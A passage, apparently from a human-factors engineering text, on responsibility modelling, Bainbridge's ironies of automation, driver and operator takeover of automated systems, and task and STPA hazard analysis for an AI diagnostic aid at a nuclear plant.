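Sommerville adds a check on authority, which here means the power to judge whether someone has met a responsibility, though Johnson used the word for having the means to perform a function. Analysts compare the people who hold this authority to judge with the management hierarchy. In the hospital, this would have shown that the nurses answered to one manager for the database and another for everything else.

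The Scottish elections of 2007 show how new technology can make an old responsibility impossible to meet. Members of the St Andrews group observed the count, in which machines read paper ballots for the first time. Party officials had traditionally guarded against corruption by making their own rough tally, normally within 5 to 10 per cent of the result. The machines were too fast for this. Staff judged doubtful ballots on a screen, and with practice they judged about one every two seconds. Officials were still formally responsible for oversight, but they often had no time to object, and the software let staff go back only one ballot.

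Lock and colleagues also found that the returning officers, who run the count, kept broadly the same responsibilities while their workload rose dramatically. A list of who was responsible for what would not have shown this increase, so the analyst also had to ask whether each person still had enough time.

### A version that software can check

The St Andrews diagrams leave some relationships vague. For example, if two agents share a responsibility, a reader may not know whether both must act or either can act alone. Simpson's formal version has precise rules so that software can analyse the model. It keeps responsibilities, agents (which Simpson calls actors) and resources, but separates "holding" a responsibility from being "required" for it. In Simpson's example, a British government minister holds a department's responsibilities and takes the blame for failures, while the department's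 most senior civil servant is required for it to work.

For a tube rupture, a modeller might write these two conditions:

```
Identify generator:: Reactor operator Active
  & ([1] Radiation readings Exists || [2] Water levels Exists)
  & <?>

Isolate generator:: Assisting operator Active
  & Identify generator Discharged
```

The symbol `&` means that both conditions must hold, and `||` means that either is enough. The numbers give the order of preference, so the crew uses water levels only if it has no radiation readings. The question mark means that success also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the crew interprets the levels correctly. "Discharged" means that somebody has met the responsibility.

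Simpson's software can run five checks on a model like this:

- Unassignment: does any responsibility lack an actor to do the work, or does any resource lack a source?
- Overload: does any actor have too many responsibilities? The initial limit is four, and modellers can give demanding ones extra weight.
- Reliance: whose work does each holder depend on, directly or through a chain?
- Criticality: how many responsibilities would fail without a given actor, resource or responsibility?
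- Discharge: can the actors meet each responsibility with what is available?

If the radiation instruments fail, as in the harder Halden accident, the crew can still identify the generator from the water levels, but because of the question mark this is only a conditional success. If the water levels are missing too, identification definitely fails, and so does isolation. The reactor operator has a criticality score of 2, because both responsibilities would fail without that person, and the assisting operator has a score of 1.

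If the shift supervisor holds the responsibility for isolation, the reliance check shows that the supervisor depends on both operators. But the supervisor's criticality score is 0, because the calculation ignores anyone who holds a responsibility but is not also a required actor. In the Halden crews, the supervisor made the final decision on doubtful steps. A modeller who considered this essential would add the supervisor as a required actor, raising the score to 1 or 2 depending on where the modeller put the requirement. The scores therefore depend on how well the modeller understands the work.

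The software cannot find duplicated or uncommunicated responsibilities, because the model does not represent them. Its check for unassigned responsibilities tests only whether a person or machine is assigned to do the work, so a job done by a machine would pass even if nobody were accountable for it.

Another weakness of Simpson's models is that they contain no durations, so they treat a resource as either ready when someone needs it or never available. An analyst would have to work out the times separately to distinguish the Halden crews that isolated the generator in time from those that were late.

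### Comparison with a RACI matrix

Many organisations already record responsibilities in a RACI matrix, a table common in project management. The letters stand for responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted and informed. By convention, each row has exactly one A. BCS's *Availability* (2025), from Britain's professional body for IT, describes using the matrix to make clear who is accountable for setting an IT service's availability target. A matrix for part of the tube rupture might look like this:

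| | Shift supervisor | Reactor operator | Assisting operator | Duty chemist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the generator | A | R | C | C |
| Isolate it | A | C | R | I |
| Test water samples | A | I | | R |

"Responsible" and "accountable" correspond closely to Simpson's "required" and "holds". The matrix is quick to make, and a row without an R shows an unassigned job as clearly as a diagram does. It would have shown the gap in the Carlisle plan if someone had thought to include a row for evacuee information.

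Analysts can find the missing rows more easily with a responsibility model, because they can trace each resource back to whoever produces it. In the matrix, the C in the chemist's column shows that the crew should consult the chemist, but not what information the crew needs, how it will arrive or what to do if it is late. A matrix may be enough for a small team in one building. The extra work of a model is easier to justify when several organisations depend on each other's information.

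### The evidence

The evidence for responsibility modelling is mainly case studies, on subjects ranging from hospital beds and floods to the production of a book, in *Modelling in Practice*. They show that researchers can use the method on real organisations and find plausible problems. Sommerville and colleagues report modelling 300-page emergency plans, so the method is not limited to small examples.

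Some of the results are less convincing because they rely on hindsight. Lock and colleagues believe that responsibility models could have revealed many of the Scottish election problems in advance, but they built the models after watching the count. A study by Harper and Newman is better evidence in this respect. According to Simpson, they modelled the responsibilities that staff at a multinational organisation felt they had, and correctly predicted that the staff would reject a new data system that did not support those responsibilities. However, this was only one prediction, and it came from a less formal kind of model.

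Simpson tested the formal version on the emergency plan for the Hunterston nuclear site in Scotland, comparing the results with an earlier responsibility modelling study. Simpson also had experts assess a model of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and studied how seven people built models. None of these studies was a controlled comparison with another method. Simpson says that much of what the earlier case studies found "may well have been possible with domain knowledge alone".

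Sommerville and colleagues say they do not claim that their method produces better requirements. They consider numerical comparisons of such methods unreliable, partly because nobody knows whether requirements were right until the system is in use. That objection is fair for requirements, but how well the method finds gaps would be much easier to test. Researchers could plant known omissions in an emergency plan, give it to several teams with and without responsibility models, and count the omissions each team found and the hours it spent. Including teams with a RACI matrix would show whether responsibility models were worth the extra effort.

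Such a test would still not show whether the model matched the real organisation. Sommerville warned in 2007 that people may forget some of their responsibilities or find them hard to describe, and that some organisations prefer to keep it unclear who would take the blame. The best way to find out was to watch people at work for a long time, which few design teams can do. According to the 2012 paper, however, people find it easy to talk about their responsibilities. Both accounts may be right, since it is easier to correct a diagram than to list everything from memory. A team with little time could therefore draft a model from the written plans and ask the people named in it to correct it.

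## What remains for the operator when a machine decides

A responsibility model can record that a shift supervisor is accountable for a machine's decision. How much the supervisor can do about a wrong decision depends on the tasks people still do after automation.

Suppose a plant installs an AI component to identify the damaged steam generator after a tube rupture. The crew no longer has to compare radiation readings and water levels, but now has to monitor whether the component is working, decide whether to accept its answer, and make the diagnosis unaided when the component gives no answer or an implausible one. The crew will tend to be left with the diagnosis in hard accidents, such as ones with failed instruments, because the component will usually handle the easy ones.

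### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out this problem for process plants and flight decks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the decisions they can specify. Operators keep the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it cannot cope.
2. To take over well, an operator needs practised skills, a working knowledge of the process and a current picture of what it is doing.
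3. People gain and keep all three mainly by controlling the process.
4. The machine now does the controlling.
5. Operators are therefore least prepared when the plant most needs them, and a more reliable machine leaves them even less prepared.

Most of the support is for the third step. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Unused skills fade, so someone who has monitored a machine for years may control the process like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time this person takes over, so the job requires more skill than normal.

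Operators need time to understand what a process is currently doing. Those running manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in seconds cannot do that. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never get that experience.

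Another irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more readings than the operator can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Checking is even harder with an AI component, because the operator cannot study its rules beforehand.

Automation can still make a plant safer, even if the crew gets worse at handling faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew working alone mishandles 2 per cent of faults, or 20 in every 1,000. A machine then deals correctly with 990 of them and leaves 10 to the crew, which is out of practice and mishandles half. The number of mishandled faults falls from 20 to five. However, a safety case that still used 2 per cent for those 10 takeovers would predict only 0.2 mishandled faults, which is 25 times too few. Analysts therefore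 need a new error probability for takeovers and cannot reuse the one from when people did all the work.

Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study in which pilots reported that, with the autopilot on, they planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies but in less depth when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

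Experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 showed that people monitor poorly. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

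Drivers of partly automated cars have a similar job. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and must be ready to act at any moment. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system.

In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. The road gave a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed, and another driver had swerved round it moments earlier. The Ford's driver had been glancing repeatedly at the central screen for directions to a charging station, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

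A week later in Philadelphia, a Ford doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stationary cars and killed both their drivers. The NTSB concluded that over-reliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, but the Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol or drugs and had probably been using a phone. The San Antonio crash is the clearer example because police found no sign that the driver was intoxicated. That driver had covered more than 11,000 miles in the car, and after thousands of uneventful miles a driver can come to believe that looking away does no harm.

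We can't tell from two crashes how often this happens. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which NTSB describes, is a better guide to the overall effect. It compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, the institute found that partial automation did not reduce crash rates. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

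### Taking over a moving car

With more advanced "conditional" automation, drivers may do something else until the car signals them to take over. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments from 48 articles. Drivers took over worse if they had been doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as reading, which also uses the eyes. There was weak evidence that they performed worse when given less time. The information cars displayed during the takeover made no difference.

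*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles to find out how much time cars should give drivers to take over. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The average was 2.72 seconds in one set of 520 cases from the literature, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not carry over directly to the road.

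The average takeover time is a poor basis for design because a minority of drivers take much longer. In an invented example, takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with an average of 2.72 seconds, a median of 2.2 seconds and a long tail of slower drivers. If the car allowed exactly the average time, about 37 per cent of drivers would run out of time. One in 20 would need more than 6.4 seconds, and one in 100 more than 10. At 70 mph, a car travels over 300 metres in 10 seconds.

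Giving every driver a very long time also has drawbacks, since drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long each driver will need, then add a margin. The idea is sensible, but they say it needs more research, and its safety would depend on correctly predicting when a driver will be slow.

Drivers who take over quickly do not necessarily take over well. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with takeover times about 65 per cent shorter and head-up displays with times about 15 per cent shorter. But shorter times were also associated with rougher control and more crashes. Urgent situations could explain part of this, because they make drivers hurry and are also more dangerous. Either way, designers should test whether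 drivers avoid the hazard as well as how soon they touch the wheel.

### Loss of skill

Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel during which software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

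Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the AI software, the doctors worked with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

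Some of the drop in detection may have had other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. Detection with the software switched on was 25.3 per cent, also lower than before the software arrived, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. In 20 randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors' own searching may have declined enough to cancel that gain, or the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

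Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
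|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the software. Their apparent gain after its removal disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, three of whom did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range. But the Norwegian measure left out the smallest growths, which doctors who have grown used to help may be most likely to miss.

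*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at a single centre that had the software in half its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without the software did not decline.

Together, these studies leave it uncertain whether the software harms skill over months or a few years. None tests Bainbridge's worst case, an operator who never does the job unaided. A nuclear crew is closer to that case than a doctor is, because the crew may never see a real tube rupture, while a doctor may perform several colonoscopies in a day.

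### When a person makes the machine's answer worse

An operator who checks an AI component may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

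The result depended strongly on which was better. If people were better alone, adding AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). If AI was better alone, adding people made the result worse than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

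Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision.

A little algebra shows why checking a good machine is so difficult. Let *p* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrules. The person improves the result only if:

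(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *w*

Suppose an AI component names the right generator 98 per cent of the time, and the crew corrects half of its errors. The crew improves on the component alone only if it overrules less than about 1 per cent of the component's right answers. If it overrules 5 per cent of them, the final answer is right only 94.1 per cent of the time. For a component that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about one right answer in 2,000.

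The inequality gives all errors equal weight, which may be wrong for a plant. If overruling a correct answer wastes five minutes and accepting a wrong one releases radioactive steam, a crew that lowers the average score could still make the plant safer.

Better AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 420 papers). In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have made mistakes, because people checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

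It is less clear whether the 2024 result applies to trained operators. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind that result and found that most experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. It also found tentative evidence of better results in studies that gave this feedback. Plant crews get feedback in simulators, but seldom from real accidents.

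### The Boeing 737 MAX

A safety assessment can be badly wrong if it assumes that people will correct a machine. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS was conventional automation and relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false reading activated it repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. The same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing another 157.

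Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and counter it with the normal controls. It had also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut power to the motor that moved the tail. US accident investigators reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that would cause the movement.

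On the real flights, the same fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first. The Lion Air pilots could not have learned about MCAS from their manuals, because Boeing had left it out. According to a 2020 report by a US congressional committee, the company assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator session.

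On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault, cut the power to the motor and landed safely, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit. But the assessment depended on nearly every crew responding correctly, and Boeing had not tested whether they would under realistic conditions. A task analysis should have listed every cue that the sensor fault would produce, including the misleading ones, and a simulator trial should then have presented them all together.

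### One person and several machines

Once machines need little attention, companies can ask one person to supervise several. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied the control of robots, called the number that one person can manage the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. Suppose each driverless car runs for 10 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes 2 minutes. While one car drives for 10 minutes, the operator can help five others and get back to the first just in time. The fan-out, which is the number of cars one operator can handle, is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

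This works only if the requests arrive one after another. If all six cars need help at once, the last one waits 10 minutes. Even unrelated requests will sometimes overlap by chance. Mary Cummings and colleagues, working on drones, therefore added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. The table shows the effect if both times vary randomly around the averages above (following exponential distributions).

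| Cars per operator | Average wait before help begins | Fan-out with the wait included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 seconds | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1 minute 18 seconds | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1 minute 59 seconds | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 minutes 51 seconds | 3.1 |

With five cars, the operator can properly manage only 3.5, so the realistic limit is four instead of six. The limit would be lower if a car could not safely wait more than a minute.

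Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses remote assistance. An agent responds to a car's request for information or suggests a path, while the car continues to do the driving. This is less demanding than remote driving, where a person steers over a video link and any delay is dangerous. The agent still faces the problem Bainbridge described, of having to decide without an up-to-date understanding of the situation, because a request may come from a street the agent was not watching a moment earlier.

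In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, which is roughly 43 cars per agent. If each request took half a minute to handle, each car would have to run for 42 × 0.5 = 21 minutes between requests under the basic formula. That could be manageable on an ordinary day. But if a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, the last car would wait about two minutes, and if the whole fleet did, the last car would wait about 21 minutes.

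On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. The company reported that the surge of requests created a backlog, and that some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A bigger team with a shared queue can handle requests that coincide by chance, but a power cut or a software fault can affect the whole fleet at once. Companies should plan their staffing around the worst shared event they consider credible, or design cars that can move out of traffic without help.

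### Remedies and how well they work

Driver monitoring systems are meant to limit over-reliance by using a camera to check where the driver is looking. BlueCruise had one in both crashes. NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. These faults are fixable, and independent testing organisations already apply stricter standards. But the investigation does not show how many crashes a better system would prevent, and no camera can confirm that a driver has understood what is ahead.

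Some protections work even if the driver isn't paying attention. Two such protections were missing from BlueCruise: drivers using it could switch off automatic emergency braking and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit (NTSB, 2026). Good evidence shows that emergency braking reduces crashes, although the versions in these two cars probably could not have coped with a stationary vehicle at that speed in the dark.

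Bainbridge similarly argued that where a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, the machine should do it without waiting for a person. An aircraft can't be shut down in flight, so its pilots need practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, training should cover general strategies for diagnosis as well as set responses.

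It is hard to say how much unaided practice is enough to maintain skill. In the three-year colonoscopy study, doctors kept their skills at a centre that did half its examinations without the software. The Polish centres also did nearly half of theirs without the software after introducing it, but detection there fell.

Better displays have had mixed results. In the driving experiments, they sometimes made takeovers faster but did not reliably improve them. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference, but in their 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

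Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person check all of it. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, which is too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results than people working alone, and better results than whichever of people or AI did better alone. They warn that this finding is exploratory and does not establish cause.

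At the nuclear plant, the crew could name the damaged generator from the water levels before seeing the component's answer. This would keep the crew in practice and make its check more independent, but it would use up much of the time the component was supposed to save. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

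## Analysing the tasks of AI components and of people who work with them

If a plant installs an AI component to identify the damaged steam generator, the design team has to redo its task analysis. ONR's *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), which has an appendix on assistive systems, tells inspectors to check that the company has analysed how the person and the machine work together. The analyst therefore has to describe the machine's share of the work as well, using a task table designed for people.

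### Filling in the task table for a machine

The earlier task table had seven rows for each goal. For an AI component that diagnoses tube ruptures, an analyst could complete only some of those rows.

| Row | Can the analyst fill it in? | Entry for the diagnostic aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Yes | Radiation alarm |
| Information needed | Partly. The inputs are known, but not how much each one affects an answer | Radiation, water level and pressure for every generator |
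| Decision | Only the goal, not the rule | Which generator is damaged? |
| Action | Yes | Display a name and a confidence figure |
| Feedback | Often there is none | Nothing tells the aid whether it was right |
| Time | Yes, by measuring it | A few seconds (assumed) |
| Possible error | The kinds of error, but not the situations that cause them | Naming a healthy generator |

The decision row is the most difficult. An analyst can interview a supervisor about a difficult diagnosis, but an AI component has no complete specification for the analyst to read, and any explanation it gives may not match how it reached its answer. Analysts can instead remove one input at a time and see whether the answer changes, much as researchers once blocked operators' sight and hearing to find out which cues they used. This shows which inputs matter in the cases tested, but not in other cases.

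Testing also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. A component that makes no mistakes in 300 test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 1 per cent, and that limit holds only if real accidents resemble the test cases.

AI components tend to make more errors when their inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose an aid is wrong in 1 per cent of ordinary accidents and 21 per cent of unusual ones, such as those with failed instruments. If one accident in 20 is unusual, the aid's average error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. A safety case that gave only this average would understate the error rate about tenfold for unusual accidents, when the crew most needs help.

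A confidence figure may not show the crew that a component's answer is wrong. Many components divide 100 per cent confidence among a fixed list of answers. If the list contains only the plant's steam generators, the aid has to name one even when no tube has broken, or when two generators are damaged. Developers can test whether answers given with 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time, but this may no longer hold when the inputs differ from those in the tests.

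Software updates can also cause problems, because a crew can gradually learn when an aid is likely to be wrong, as it does with a colleague. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 15, but 10 of the 15 are in cases that the old version got right. The new version is more accurate, but the crew has learned to trust the aid in those 10 cases. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that, for this reason, an update that makes an AI system more accurate can make the person and the system perform worse together.

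### When to repeat the analysis

ONR expects companies to keep reviewing how an assistive system performs and how people use it, and to check that the risk assessment is still valid. The company should decide beforehand which changes will require new work. A reasonable list for the diagnostic aid would be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version, or retraining on new data | All stored test cases, then simulator sessions on those where the answer changed |
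| Replaced or recalibrated instruments | Tests of the aid with the new readings |
| Plant modification that alters normal levels or pressures | Tests of the aid, and the cues and limits in the task table |
| The aid starts to operate valves as well as advise | The whole analysis, beginning with function allocation |
| Smaller crew, or extra duties for the same crew | Time and workload checks |
| Crews accept almost every answer, or overrule far more than expected | Error predictions and training |

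The fifth row is easy to miss because the aid itself has not changed. ONR wants evidence that a system reduces workload before a company gives its operators other jobs, since those jobs may take all their attention. A component that keeps learning in service would need constant re-analysis, so a plant would probably have to freeze it between reviews.

### Who can do a task and who can help

Interdependence analysis considers who could support the performer of a task as well as who should perform it. Matthew Johnson (not the author of the flight-deck report discussed earlier) and colleagues published the method in 2014 in *Coactive Design*, which aims to make robots work more like teammates and less like remote-controlled tools. It has four main steps:

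1. List the tasks and the abilities that each one needs.
2. Rate each possible performer as able to do the task reliably alone, able to do it with some errors, able to contribute only with help, or unable to do it.
3. Rate everyone else's support as making the task faster, making it more reliable, being essential, or being impossible.
4. Work out what the performer and supporter need to know about each other, and how each could influence the other.

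The last step produces three kinds of requirement. People and machines must be able to observe each other's relevant state, predict what the other will do, and direct each other where necessary. The table applies this to the tube rupture, using assumed ratings.

| Task | Aid | Crew | Possible support | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare readings, all instruments working | Alone, with some errors | Alone, with some errors | Each can make the other more reliable | Crew can see which readings the aid used |
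| Compare readings, some instruments failed | Only with help | Alone, with more errors | Crew identifies the failed instruments | Crew can exclude an instrument and get a new answer |
| Decide whether to wait for water samples | Unable | Alone | Aid can report that its evidence is weak | Crew knows in advance when the aid will withhold an answer |
| Close the valves | Unable | Alone | None | Aid receives valve positions, so it stops recommending a completed step |

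This analysis suggests using both performers for the first task, whereas a Fitts list would give it to whichever made fewer errors. The second row shows a control that designers might otherwise have left out. The ratings are judgements. An AI component's rating can also change with the situation, so the table treats failed instruments separately.

Johnson's team used the approach in a 2013 competition for simulated disaster-response robots, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, and finished first out of 26 teams. The result is encouraging, but one win doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the team's skill.

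### STPA: people and machines as controllers

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. They model a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that each controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about what it controls. This is a mental model in a person and stored data in a machine. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts language-model agents as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs.

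The analyst works through four steps:

1. Define the losses to avoid, and the hazards (dangerous states of the whole system) that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can command what and what feedback each controller gets.
3. Find the situations in which each command would be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a command when it is needed, give it when it is harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too long or too short a time.
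4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including through a wrong belief, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2013) applied STPA to the valve that shuts a steam generator's main steam line. The plant was a generalised version of the EPR, a pressurised water reactor with fully digital controls. Four controllers could order the valve to close: the operator, the automatic protection system, its automatic backup, and a separate control system through which the operator could also send commands. A further module decided which command to pass on.

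Closing the valve is a single command, so its duration does not matter. The other types of unsafe command all apply:

| Unsafe command | Result |
|---|---|
| Valve left open after a tube breaks | Radioactive water keeps escaping into the steam side |
| Valve closed when nothing is leaking | The reactor shuts down unnecessarily |
| Valve closed when other cooling is inadequate | The reactor may overheat |
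| Valve closed too early, while the generator's pressure is high | Pressure rises further and may damage equipment |
| Valve closed too late | Radioactive water has already escaped |

Thomas then considered all 16 combinations of four conditions: whether a tube had broken, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the steam line was leaking, and whether other cooling was adequate. In seven of them, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous. All seven combined a break or leak with inadequate cooling elsewhere. Thomas consulted nuclear engineers and regulators and found that previous safety analyses of how to control the valve might not have covered these situations.

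The group provisionally chose to leave the valve open if only a tube had broken, accepting some contamination to keep the reactor cool, and to close it in the other six situations. Existing controllers took no account of the other cooling and might close the valve after any rupture. Thomas stressed that specialists needed to review these choices.

Once added, the AI aid could correctly name the damaged generator and the crew could still close the valve while the other cooling systems are inadequate. Nobody would have made a diagnostic error, and the aid would score 100 per cent in an accuracy test, but the command would still be hazardous. An analyst can find the problem from the control structure, which shows that the aid receives no information about the other cooling systems and that its display gives the crew none. The designers could show the state of those systems beside the generator's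 name.

The handbook also uses responsibilities to find missing feedback. The crew is responsible for overruling the aid when it is wrong. To recognise that it is wrong, they need readings that do not pass through it.

Timing may be especially difficult. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors of timing and duration could be hard to overcome when AI and human controllers work at different speeds. An aid might revise its answer every second, while the crew needs up to three minutes to close the valves. If the answer changes while the crew is closing them, the crew needs a rule for whether to stop.

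*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems that use machine learning, recommends repeating the analysis whenever a remedy changes the control structure. For example, if designers add an automatic warning because pilots check distances unreliably, the warning is a new controller that can fail in its own ways.

STPA does not estimate probabilities, so engineers still need human reliability analysis for a risk assessment. It also assumes the worst case and gives no credit for safeguards, so it can produce a long list of problems without showing which matter most. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research organisation, adds a scoring system for ranking the results and an optional extension for human-machine interaction. The nuclear industry has used STPA since about 2011, and a study for the NRC concluded that the agency could use it to simplify its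 guidance on digital controls.

### Predicting errors in an AI component's output

When an AI component advises a person, its output is feedback to that person. Thomas suggests that feedback can be unsafe in the same four ways as a command. Analysts can therefore check each output against a short list of possible errors, much as they check each human step in SHERPA.

| Type of unsafe feedback | Example from the diagnostic aid | What the crew may wrongly believe | Remedy |
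|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No answer, because an input has failed | No tube has broken | Display "no answer" and the reason |
| Incorrect | Names a healthy generator | The named generator is damaged | Check the water levels independently |
| Correct but badly timed | Names the right generator after the crew has started isolating another | The message repeats the earlier answer | Sound an alert when the answer changes |
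| Stopped too soon or shown too long | The name stays on a frozen screen | The answer is up to date | Display the time of the last update |

An AI component can also give the right answer with a misleading confidence figure or explanation. This does no immediate harm, but the crew learns to rely on a signal that will mislead them later. Analysts should therefore apply the list separately to the name, the confidence figure and the explanation.

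ONR's advice on displays addresses several of these errors. An inspector may ask how a system shows the options it rejected, and how it indicates that a sensor is offline and that the recommendation might change if the sensor came back. The inspector may also consider how hard it is to overrule the system. An operator who must click through three warnings to overrule it will do so less often, even when the system is wrong.

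### The tube rupture with a diagnostic aid

These analyses lead to a new task table for identifying the damaged generator. In it, the assisting reactor operator makes a diagnosis without seeing the aid's answer, and then the shift supervisor compares the two.

| Goal | Performer | Cue | Information needed | Feedback | Possible error |
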